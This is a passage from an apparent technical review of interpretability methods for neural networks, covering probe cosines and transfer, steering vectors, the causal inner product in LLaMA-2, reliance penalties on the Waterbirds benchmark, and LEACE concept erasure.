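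### Cosines and transfer between tasks

Research on whether language models represent truth has tested the inference from small cosines to independence more directly. If a probe that detects wrong answers in one subject also works in another, its outputs must be related to those of the second subject's own probe, and researchers can check whether the cosine between the two probes predicts this.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, to detect whether a model's answer was correct. Most probes did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. The correlation between a pair's cosine and how well its probes transferred was 0.59, so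 the cosines accounted for 35% of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues conclude that the geometry causes the failures.

The failures don't show that the tasks have separate representations of truth. In the same paper, a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than probes trained on each one. Azizian and colleagues interpret this as further evidence of orthogonality, because adding up the separate probes worked about as well. The single probe's result also means that one direction can work fairly well for all seven tasks.

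*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) makes a similar inference from three tasks. In all five models, every pair of correctness directions had a cosine of at most 0.31, and the paper describes the directions as lying in "near-independent subspaces". It argues that high dimensionality can't explain the low cosines, because a single general representation of correctness would have produced strongly aligned directions. This argument holds only if the directions are estimated precisely and don't mostly reflect other differences between the tasks.

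Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds, and on several kinds of lying. They compared the ordinary cosine between two probes with a version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data. This weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. The correlation explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In simulations with five data distributions, the correlation always explained at least 95% of the variation, but the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

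The 98% is less surprising than it seems, because a probe tested on the kind of statement it was trained on was almost always right. Its score can therefore nearly stand in for the label, and a second probe whose score correlates with the first probe's must correlate with the label too. The experiment mainly confirms that the covariance formula works on real representations and that ignoring Σ loses much of the information.

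Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on other kinds of truth almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the data together detected every kind well. Poor transfer can therefore mean that neither probe found a direction that works for both kinds.

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that two independent, balanced yes-or-no labels have nearly orthogonal decision axes if the representation varies little along each axis within a class. When the axes are the differences of means δ_A and δ_B, this low variation makes the score along δ_A depend almost entirely on label A. Since A is independent of B, the average score is almost the same with and without B. The difference between those two averages is δ_A·δ_B, which must therefore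 be close to zero. For balanced labels with low variation of this kind, a large cosine is evidence of dependence, but a small one does not show independence. The proof does not cover probe weights that differ from the differences of means.

### Steering six states at once

The Shopee researchers' second argument for independence uses steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its representations. They added all six probe vectors, each scaled to length 1 and at its own layer, while the model answered 16 factual questions. They argue that if the states are independent, each should change as predicted without disturbing the others. They measured the changes with six scores based on features of the answers such as length, formatting and cautious phrases.

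Five of the six scores moved in the predicted direction in the 30-billion-parameter model, four did in the largest model, and one, three and three did in the other three models. That makes 16 out of 30, when coin tosses would give 15 on average. By chance, a single model would have five or more out of six 11% of the time, and at least one of five models would about 44% of the time.

Comparing the effects of steering each state alone and steering all six together is more informative. In the 30-billion-parameter model, steering towards evaluation awareness, self-assessed capability or perceived risk alone lowered the corresponding score by 0.18, 0.14 and 0.12, but adding all six vectors together raised the same scores by 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. Independent controls should have about the same effect alone as in combination. However, the two experiments used different baselines and different questions,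 and few questions each, so the reversal may be noise, in which case the five successes may be noise too.

The scores also overlap, because shorter answers raise the scores for both computational effort and intentionality, and more section headings raise those for both evaluation awareness and self-assessed capability. A single vector that made answers more orderly could therefore move several scores at once. The answers stayed coherent when all six vectors were added, but that result is consistent with either six independent controls or one general change of style.

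### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

Vectors can have the same effect on a model even when they are exactly orthogonal. A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model with 2,048-dimensional representations, started with a vector that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. An optimisation procedure then searched for another vector, orthogonal to the first, that produced similar representations at layer 16. Repeating the search, with each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones, produced more than 800 vectors that made the model write code, mostly in Python.

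One proposed explanation is that the layers in between map these different inputs to nearly the same output. Different code vectors did produce very similar representations at layer 16, while random vectors produced much less similar ones. But the search had selected the code vectors for this similarity, so observing it doesn't explain how the layers produce it.

A linear mechanism might explain the effect. Suppose that only the component along one unit vector g matters for writing code. The squared cosines between g and any set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can all have a cosine with g of 1/√800, or about 0.035. The later vectors had a length of about 20, so each could move the representation by 0.7 along g. The original vector, with length 7, would do the same if its cosine with g were 0.1. Consistent with this account, the later vectors stopped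 working when shortened to length 7. Averages of several code vectors worked once they were scaled back up to the length of a single one. Because the later vectors are so long, they may also push the model into states that no real prompt produces.

Later work has confirmed the general point in other settings. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that removing one direction can change how strongly later layers express an orthogonal one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven prompt formats for producing steering vectors, using 36 datasets about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. The formats produced vectors with distinct directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same datasets.

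The same thing happens when directions are used to detect a concept rather than to change behaviour. Ying and colleagues trained a probe to recognise truth in all their kinds of statement, removed its direction from the representations, and trained another on what was left. The first five directions they found this way were mutually orthogonal, and each distinguished true from false with high accuracy in every domain. The answers of such probes can't be independent on a balanced set of statements. If two probes are each right 90% of the time, for example, they must give the same answer at least 80% of the time.

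## Word directions in LLaMA-2: an inner product built from covariance

Comparing probes by their cosines assumes that the angle between two vectors is meaningful. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue that the ordinary inner product is arbitrary for language models. They replace it with a "causal inner product", under which two concepts are orthogonal if either can change without the other. They build it from a covariance matrix that describes the words in the model's vocabulary, not the texts the model reads, so a zero inner product does not imply that two concepts are statistically unrelated in those texts.

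### Angles depend on the coordinates

A language model chooses the next word much as CLIP chooses a class. Its last layer produces a representation h of the text so far, and the model stores an output vector u(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The score for y is h·u(y), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. So each u(y) is the weight vector of a linear classifier for y.

Suppose we replace every output vector by Au(y) + β, where A is an invertible matrix and β a fixed vector, and every representation by A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. A word's score becomes

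(A⁻ᵀh)·(Au(y) + β) = h·u(y) + (A⁻ᵀh)·β.

The last term is the same for every word, so softmax cancels it and the probabilities don't change. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it has the same value whichever set of coordinates is used.

Take a vocabulary of four words, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), and their French equivalents "roi" at (0, 1) and "reine" at (1, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0), which is at a right angle to the step from English to French, (0, 1). If we multiply the word vectors by a matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first step stays at (1, 0) but the second becomes (1, 1), and the angle between them shrinks to 45°. A text's representation changes from (2, 3) to (2, 1), and the four words still score 0, 2, 3 and 5.

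Some inner products keep their value when an invertible matrix B changes the representation from h to Bh. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe weights and vectors added to a representation transform differently. An added vector v becomes Bv and a weight vector w becomes B⁻ᵀw, so w·v stays the same. Reliance is an inner product of this kind, provided that the concept vector stands for a change in h. The angle between two probes, or between two differences of means, can change under B.

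This can affect how a model runs. A transformer's attention mechanism compares vectors called queries with vectors called keys, and one can change the coordinates of both without changing the result. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. Because a change of coordinates can change these cosines, two versions of a model that compute exactly the same function can discard different tokens.

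### Concepts that can vary freely

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are separable, as the four words show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both changes at once. An inner product is called causal if it gives zero for every separable pair.

To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let V be the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counted once. Their inner product of two concept vectors is

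c₁ᵀV⁻¹c₂.

Whitening the output vectors and then taking their ordinary inner product gives the same number as the causal inner product. This number doesn't depend on the coordinates, because V changes together with the vectors. In the original coordinates of the four words, V is ¼ times the identity, so the two steps are orthogonal under both inner products. In the new coordinates, the steps are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and V⁻¹ has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8), so their causal inner product is 4 − 4 = 0.

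The matrix V⁻¹ also turns a concept vector c into a steering vector V⁻¹c. The dot product of c with h measures the concept, since h·(u(queen) − u(king)) is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Adding V⁻¹c to h changes the concept. In the new coordinates, the steering vector for gender is V⁻¹(1, 0) = (4, −4). Adding it to h raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 4 and leaves the log-odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged, because (4, −4)·(1, 1) = 0.

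A causal inner product of zero therefore guarantees that steering one concept in this way leaves the other concept's score unchanged. This guarantee concerns reliance and holds for any input text.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the proposal on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They chose 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital letters, gender and pairs of languages. For each concept, they took 4 to 63 word pairs and averaged the differences between the two words' output vectors. Both words had to be single tokens, which ruled out "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess".

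They first checked whether the word pairs for a concept point the same way by comparing each pair with the average of the others. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs aligned with that average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

Most pairs of concepts had causal inner products near zero. The larger values were mainly between related concepts, such as verb forms or languages. Capitalisation also had a noticeable inner product with most language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

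In a steering test, the researchers added increasing amounts of the gender vector to the representation of "Long live the", and the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word changed to "woman". Across 15 such texts, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" stayed about the same.

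The second half of that result adds little to the inner products, which already largely determine how steering at the last layer changes the log-odds. A further check, that the scores of separable concepts are uncorrelated over the 32,000 tokens, adds nothing either. The scores along the two steering vectors have covariance

(V⁻¹c₁)ᵀV(V⁻¹c₂) = c₁ᵀV⁻¹c₂,

which is the causal inner product again.

The ordinary inner product also did surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, making most separable concepts nearly orthogonal. Park and colleagues suggest that the starting weights or some side effect of training may favour output vectors with nearly equal variance in all directions. So a particular trained model's coordinates need not be arbitrary, even though the choice of coordinates is arbitrary in principle. Yao and colleagues accept this but say researchers should show that such geometry is stable across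 training runs before treating it as more than a fact about one run.

The causal inner product still had advantages over the ordinary one. Under the ordinary inner product, the direction from common to uncommon words was far from orthogonal to many separable concepts, and English-to-French was nearly orthogonal to French-to-German. The causal inner product made the word-frequency direction closer to orthogonal to those concepts and the two translation directions less orthogonal to each other. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, only the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings.

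### The vocabulary and the texts

The correlations between concepts in a vocabulary can be very different from those in texts. Park and colleagues note in a footnote that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural language.

Return to the four words in their original coordinates, where the gender score is h₁ and the language score is h₂. Suppose we run the model on 100 texts, and the French ones are mostly about men:

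| Words the model favours | Representation | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Female, English | (2, −2) | 40 |
| Male, French | (−2, 2) | 40 |
| Female, French | (2, 2) | 10 |
| Male, English | (−2, −2) | 10 |

The model favours a female word in 80% of the English texts and 20% of the French ones, and the two scores have a correlation of −0.6. The causal inner product is still exactly zero, because V depends only on the four output vectors and not on the texts.

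We need the covariance matrix Σ of the representations to determine whether the scores are correlated across texts. Three inner products of the same two concept vectors therefore measure different things.

| Inner product | Meaning of a zero | Depends on the coordinates? |
|---|---|---|
| c₁·c₂ | The vectors are at a right angle | Yes |
| c₁ᵀV⁻¹c₂ | Steering one concept with V⁻¹c leaves the other's score unchanged | No |
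| c₁ᵀΣc₂ | The two scores are uncorrelated across texts | No |

The last two would always be zero in the same cases only if Σ were a multiple of V⁻¹. In the example, V⁻¹ is 4 times the identity, while Σ has rows (4, −2.4) and (−2.4, 4).

In one LLaMA-2 experiment, Park and colleagues scored random passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias for several concepts. The French-to-Spanish score separated the two languages, but the gender score did not. This is evidence that gender and language are roughly unrelated in those passages, but it comes from the scores, not from the angle between the vectors.

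That experiment also illustrates an advantage of building concept vectors from word pairs. If the French texts used to train a probe were disproportionately about men, the probe might also learn to use gender to detect French. The difference between "roi" and "king" would not pick up that correlation from those texts.

### Whitening makes arbitrary vectors nearly orthogonal

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, ICLR 2025 blog track) objects that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal. If so, near-zero inner products between separable concepts are not evidence that the model has learned to separate them.

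Their argument starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as words. Whitening can then spread the words out so evenly that any two differences between separate pairs of words are orthogonal, whatever the words mean. As an illustration, they divide six letters into invented categories, "bleggs" (a, b, c) and "rubes" (d, e, f), and divide the bleggs again into three kinds of one letter each. The orthogonality relations that are supposed to reveal a hierarchy of concepts hold for these categories too. (They represent "blegg" by the sum of its letters' vectors, for which one of the relations fails, but it holds for the average.)

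Real models have more words than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the word vectors orthogonal. For this case, Golechha and colleagues rely on the small cosines between random vectors, typically about 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

One can also derive a limit without assuming that the vectors are random. Let there be k words in d dimensions. After whitening, the covariance matrix is the identity, so the squared length of a word's vector averages d. The squared inner product of two words, averaged over all k² ordered pairs including each word with itself, is also d. The pairs of a word with itself account for at least kd² of the total k²d, which leaves at most k²d − kd² for the other k(k − 1) pairs. The root-mean-square inner product of two different words is therefore at most

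√(d(k − d)/(k − 1)).

For LLaMA-2, this limit is about 60, or 1.5% of the average squared length. It is the same for trained and random vectors. It applies only to the average pair, so particular words can still be close together.

Golechha and colleagues also ran three controls with the original code. The controls mainly targeted a follow-up paper, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which gives concepts such as "animal" and "mammal" their own vectors in Gemma-2B. The first used emotions, including the opposites joy and sadness. The second used five nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The third replaced the trained output vectors with random ones. All three produced plots much like the original ones for animals.

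Despite this criticism, the alignment of word pairs in LLaMA-2 is still evidence that the model has concept directions, because whitening random vectors would not make "queen" minus "king" parallel to "woman" minus "man". The larger inner products within groups are harder to judge because word pairs for different concepts can share a word. For example, "accept" appears in the pairs for both the third person and the past tense. Even if all whitened word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepted" minus "accept" would have a cosine of ½ because both subtract the same vector. Shuffling the output vectors among the words would show how much of the pattern comes from shared words.

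### The reply and its limits

A member of the original team replied in the comments on the critics' earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, pointing out that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. When the team estimated one, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. The critics had expected opposites to have a negative cosine. According to the critics, the team answered that the two concepts are separable, because some texts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The critics were still concerned about what this would mean for steering.

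The reply also conceded that the first experiments lacked baselines, and described several new ones for the claim that the vector p for "animal" is orthogonal to m − p, where m is the vector for "mammal". If p·(m − p) = 0, then p·m = p·p, so the projection of m onto p is p itself. Here, orthogonality reflects a close relation between the two concepts.

One baseline replaced the parent concept with a random one, and the orthogonality disappeared. In their survey, Lee and colleagues regard this result as trivial. A random vector r is nearly orthogonal to m in high dimensions, so r·(m − r) is close to −r·r, which can't be near zero.

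Another baseline shuffled the output vectors among the words, and the orthogonality remained because every word in the "mammal" list was also in the "animal" list. The team therefore estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, and only the real vectors stayed orthogonal. This is the strongest part of the reply, because neither whitening nor high dimensionality explains why an animal vector should also be present in mammals that were not used to estimate it. The result supports the claim that the model represents the hierarchy, but it does not make near-zero inner products between unrelated concepts useful as evidence again.

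*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also concludes that hierarchical geometry is real, but shows that it can arise from how often words appear near each other, even when concept directions are not exactly orthogonal.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the random-vector finding weakened the earlier claims about orthogonality. Whitening may still be useful for other purposes. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) looked for interpretable features in a model's output vectors and found no meaningful ones without whitening.

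Lee and colleagues also stress that the theory covers only the last layer, where the model multiplies h directly by the output vectors. At earlier layers, the model processes the representation further before computing word scores, so V has no established role there. Park and colleagues left those layers to future work. Many probing and steering studies use earlier layers, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of the network.

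The reliance on word pairs also limits the method. Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear which single-token pairs would define sycophancy or truthfulness, and that even "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, since they are also neighbouring playing cards. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the follow-up method can't handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and studies hierarchies in the intermediate layers instead.

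## Birds and backgrounds: orthogonality as a test of what a classifier uses

When two concepts in LLaMA-2 have a causal inner product of zero, steering one is guaranteed to leave the other's score unchanged. The ordinary inner product of a classifier's weights w and a concept vector c gives the same kind of guarantee, which is the best reason to calculate it. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, prove that for a linear classifier, seven measures of reliance on a concept are all zero exactly when w·c = 0.

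### Measures of reliance

Let c have length 1, and suppose we have subtracted the mean from every representation, so that the concept scores average zero. The gradient measure is the rate at which the classifier's score rises as h moves along c. This rate equals w·c at every h.

The deletion measure removes the component of h along c and records how much the score falls:

w·h − w·(h − (c·h)c) = (c·h)(w·c).

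The shuffle measure gives the input the concept score of another input h̃, drawn at random, and keeps the rest of h. The score changes by

w·(h + (c·h̃ − c·h)c) − w·h = (c·h̃ − c·h)(w·c).

The classifier's constant cancels in both calculations. Each result is w·c multiplied by a number that depends only on concept scores, so both are zero for every input if w·c = 0. Fel and colleagues square the changes and average them to get one number for the whole population.

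| Measure | What happens to the concept score | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rises by a tiny amount | (w·c)² |
| Deletion | Becomes zero, its average | Var(c·h) × (w·c)² |
| Shuffle | Becomes another input's score | 2 Var(c·h) × (w·c)² |

The last row has a factor of 2 because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. The other four measures, including adding random noise along c, reduce to a positive multiple of (w·c)² in the same way.

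The proof (Proposition 5 in Fel and colleagues) requires the concept score to vary across inputs. If the score is the same for every input, deleting or shuffling it has no effect, so the measures based on deletion and shuffling are zero even when w·c is not. The gradient measure would still indicate reliance on the concept. LayerNorm creates a direction along which the score is constant.

Some plausible measures fail even when the concept varies. Earlier work penalised the gradient of the training loss instead of the gradient of the score. For a linear classifier with squared loss, this penalty is the training loss multiplied by (w·c)², so it is zero for any classifier that fits the training data perfectly, even one that uses only the concept.

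Fel and colleagues also use the measures during training. They add the average squared change to the training loss, multiplied by a number λ that sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose at least one of the classifiers with the lowest possible training loss has w·c = 0. Its penalty is zero, so another classifier can equal its total only by also having the lowest loss and w·c = 0. For any positive λ, the best classifiers are therefore the ones that fit the data as well as possible without relying on the concept. (Strictly, this leaves out logistic regression on classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because larger weights always lower the loss further and no classifier has the lowest.)

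### Training birds that always match their backgrounds

The Waterbirds benchmark shows why such a penalty can be useful. Its images show birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the usual version, most training birds have a matching background. Fel and colleagues built a stricter version in which all 2,066 training birds do.

Suppose a network represents each photograph by two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each 1 for water and −1 for land. Birds and backgrounds always match in training, so every training photograph is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The weight vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) give identical scores to all of these photographs and therefore have the same training loss. But they give a waterbird on land, (1, −1), scores of 1, 0 and −1. A penalty for not being orthogonal to the background direction, c = (0, 1),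 is zero only for (1, 0), which uses only the bird.

The experiment used a version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, that represents each photograph by 384 numbers. To find the background vector, the researchers pasted each of 64 birds onto a water background and a land background, making 128 images, and took the difference between the two groups' mean representations. They didn't need to know which birds were waterbirds.

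The researchers tested the classifiers on 256 other birds, half of each kind, again with both backgrounds, which gives four groups of 128 images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. When they trained the whole network without a penalty, it was 51.6%. With the penalties, it was between 93% and 97.7%.

Proposition 5 doesn't strictly cover those classifiers, because they had three layers and so no single weight vector. It does cover the linear classifiers the researchers trained on DINOv2's unchanged representations. With these linear classifiers, all seven penalties gave worst-group accuracy above 95%, close to the result of training on balanced data. Non-linear classifiers on the same representations exceeded 94%.

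Fel and colleagues used the same method to train two chain saw classifiers on the same representations, one to rely on the saw and the other on the wood around it. When they covered the saw in the photographs, the first classifier's score fell by about 63% and the second's barely changed. When they covered the wood, the second's score fell by about 75% and the first's rose slightly. Saws and wood often appear together, so each classifier's output could be statistically related to both objects, even though each relied mainly on one.

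### The same classifier in two populations

In the simplified version of Waterbirds, the classifier with weights w = (1, 0) has w·c = 0, so it ignores the background in both the training and test photographs. Its answers still match the background in every training photograph, because every waterbird there is on water and every landbird is on land. In the test photographs, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the classifier answers "waterbird" for half the water scenes and half the land scenes, and its answers give no information about the background.

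The published accuracies imply almost the same contrast for a real network. With the best penalty, accuracy averaged over three training runs was at least 97.7% in each of the four test groups. Among test images where bird and background match, as they do in the training set, a correct answer about the bird also identifies the background, so the network's answers identify the background in at least 97.7% of these images. In the full test set, however, the share of "waterbird" answers must lie between 48.85% and 51.15% on each background, so it differs by at most 2.3 percentage points between the two backgrounds.

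Reliance thus depends only on the classifier, while statistical importance also depends on the population. A marginal test like the one for CLIP would correctly reject independence on the training photographs. If someone published the classifier's answers for a similar collection, readers could infer where nearly every photograph appeared to have been taken. A biologist who wants to use the classifier at a new site needs to know instead whether unfamiliar backgrounds will change its answers.

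The test set can address the biologist's concern because Fel and colleagues pasted every bird onto both backgrounds, which makes the background independent of the bird. Any association between the background and the classifier's answer must then come from the background's effect on the answer. In this population, a statistical test of the background's importance also tests whether the classifier relies on it. The test works for any classifier, linear or not, and doesn't require access to the weights.

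*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formally defines what it means to pass such a test. A predictor passes if it makes the same prediction for any two inputs that differ only by an intervention on one factor, such as the background. Such pairs are often unavailable, so the paper also derives consequences of the definition that researchers can check in ordinary data. Which consequences apply depends on the causal structure behind the data.

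### Choosing the background vector

Finding a suitable c requires data, even though calculating w·c afterwards does not. In the Waterbirds training set, the photographs with water backgrounds are exactly the photographs of waterbirds, so the difference of means between backgrounds is also the difference of means between kinds of bird. A classifier orthogonal to that vector would have a score uncorrelated with the kind of bird, which is what it is meant to predict. The 128 paired images avoid this problem because each bird appears in both background averages.

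Even with suitable images, the result depends on how the background vector is computed. Fel and colleagues compared several background vectors, using the same type of penalty on DINOv2's unchanged representations. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the weights of a logistic regression probe. With the direction that linear discriminant analysis would use, it was only 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one.

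The distinction between filters and patterns explains the order. Changing the background moves h along the pattern. A penalty along a probe's weights can leave much of that movement unpenalized, because the most accurate probe gives little weight to directions in which representations vary for other reasons.

One vector may also be too few. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, which is easy to see in the image. The training set had 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. A penalty along a single drain vector closed most of this gap, but penalising eight directions worked better. The researchers suggest this is because drains differ in side,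 position and course, or because other cues, such as image borders, were also confounded with the disease. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

### What linear concept erasure requires

Instead of changing the classifier, one can try to remove the concept from the representation. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with a formula. The paper that introduced it, *LEACE* (2023), proves that the following conditions are equivalent for a yes-or-no label:

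- No linear predictor of the label does better than a constant, under any convex loss such as squared or logistic loss.
- The average representation is the same with and without the concept.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the label.

The second condition implies the first because a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation. With a convex loss, replacing every output in a group with the group's average output never raises the loss. If the two groups have the same average representation, they also have the same average output, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant prediction.

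Projecting out a probe's weights does not generally meet these conditions. Let u be the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, δ the difference of means and p the share of inputs with the concept. The covariance between the representation and the label starts as p(1 − p)δ. Removing the component of every representation along u changes it to

p(1 − p)(δ − (u·δ)u),

which is zero only if δ is a multiple of u. Otherwise another linear probe can still detect the concept.

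LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ instead. If μ is the mean representation and Σ is invertible, it replaces h by

h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ.

The number in square brackets is the scaled output of a linear discriminant probe. LEACE therefore subtracts along the pattern, by an amount that the filter determines. Of all the linear maps (with an added constant) that reduce the covariance to zero, this one changes the representations least in average squared distance.

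In the original collection of 100 photographs, the probe for "road" has weights (0, 1) and the difference of means is (0.6, 1). Projecting out the weights sets the second coordinate to 0 and leaves the first unchanged. LEACE sets the second coordinate to 0.5 for every photograph and subtracts 0.6 × (h₂ − 0.5) from the first.

| Content | Photographs | First coordinate after projecting out the probe's weights | First coordinate after LEACE |
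|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and road | 40 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Wheels only | 10 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Road only | 10 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0.3 |

After the projection, the first coordinate still averages 0.8 with a road and 0.2 without one. After LEACE, both averages are 0.5. Non-linear dependence can remain, and a simple threshold reveals it here because the wheels classifier, with its constant of −½, still outputs "yes" for exactly the same 50 photographs.

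LEACE also makes the wheels classifier rely on the road. Applying the weights (1, 0) after LEACE is equivalent to applying (1, −0.6) to the original representation, apart from a constant, so the inner product with c = (0, 1) changes from 0 to −0.6. This is the same kind of cancellation as in the Gaussian example with weights (−0.8, 1).

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this conflict. In the photographs, suppose some method erased the road separately within each group, so that photographs with wheels had the same average representation m₁ whether or not they showed a road, and those without wheels had the same average m₀. Over the whole collection, the averages with and without a road would be

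0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ and 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀.

They differ by 0.6(m₁ − m₀), which is zero only if wheels are no longer linearly detectable either. So when the task and the concept are associated, we cannot keep the task's linear signal and also erase the concept both over the whole population and within each task group. In the Waterbirds training set the association is perfect, so fitting LEACE to the background on that set would remove all linear information about the kind of bird.

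He and colleagues applied LEACE to face photographs from CelebA and found that concepts remained detectable within task groups for all four image models they tested. In hospital X-rays, chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their modified method erases the concept within each task group. It recovered most of the task accuracy lost with LEACE, but it deliberately keeps any information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis alone.

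A similar conflict may explain a result in *LEACE*, which erased gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158. Gender and profession are associated in these biographies, so giving men and women the same average representation overall does not guarantee the same average within each profession.

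Iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its weights, is also wasteful. The researchers used both this method and LEACE to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's representations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection had removed 360 after 20 rounds, yet a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always choosing the most common one.

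The choice of erasure method can also affect estimates of reliance. When the researchers used LEACE to erase parts of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. An older erasure method that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24. The researchers concluded that the older method damages other useful features and would overstate reliance on parts of speech. The LEACE figure may also be too high, because a word's part of speech is correlated with many of its other properties, and erasing it removes some information about those too.

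### Representations that no input produces

All these measures change the concept score while leaving the rest of the representation alone. Critics object that the result may be a representation that no input would produce. The dispute began with ordinary input features, where Chen and colleagues describe it as a choice between being true to the model and true to the data.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends changing one feature alone. Its example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with two yes-or-no features that are always equal in the data. This example has the same structure as a bird classifier on the Waterbirds training set. A Shapley calculation that preserves the correlation gives the unused feature x₂ half the credit for every output, while one that breaks the correlation gives it none.

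They argue that an algorithm's inputs are the causes of its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding things in the world. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it to a value and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, even if the resulting combination never occurs. This justifies the calculation as a description of the algorithm. Their numerical experiments add little support, because for a linear model they take the correct answer to be a feature's weight times its deviation from the mean, which is the formula that breaking the correlations gives, apart from sampling error.

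*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces one argument against breaking correlations between features to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who objected that it means evaluating the model at unrealistic points and can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) adds that the model must then extrapolate into regions with little or no training data.

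The other argument is that it can be worth detecting indirect influence, such as that of a sensitive attribute left out of the model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers consider it an advantage if a method assigns importance to a feature the model never uses directly.

If w·c = 0, moving h along c leaves a linear classifier's score unchanged even if no input produces the resulting point, so the objection about unrealistic points doesn't apply. If w·c is not zero, the formula still gives the exact change in score, but real inputs may never differ along c alone. For example, a model that predicts income from age and years of work experience uses its weight for age even when computing an output for a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience, but that output may not matter because no such person exists.

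The objection is more serious for non-linear networks. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common ways of changing representations, including moving them along a difference of means. All three produced representations with a noticeably different distribution from the natural ones.

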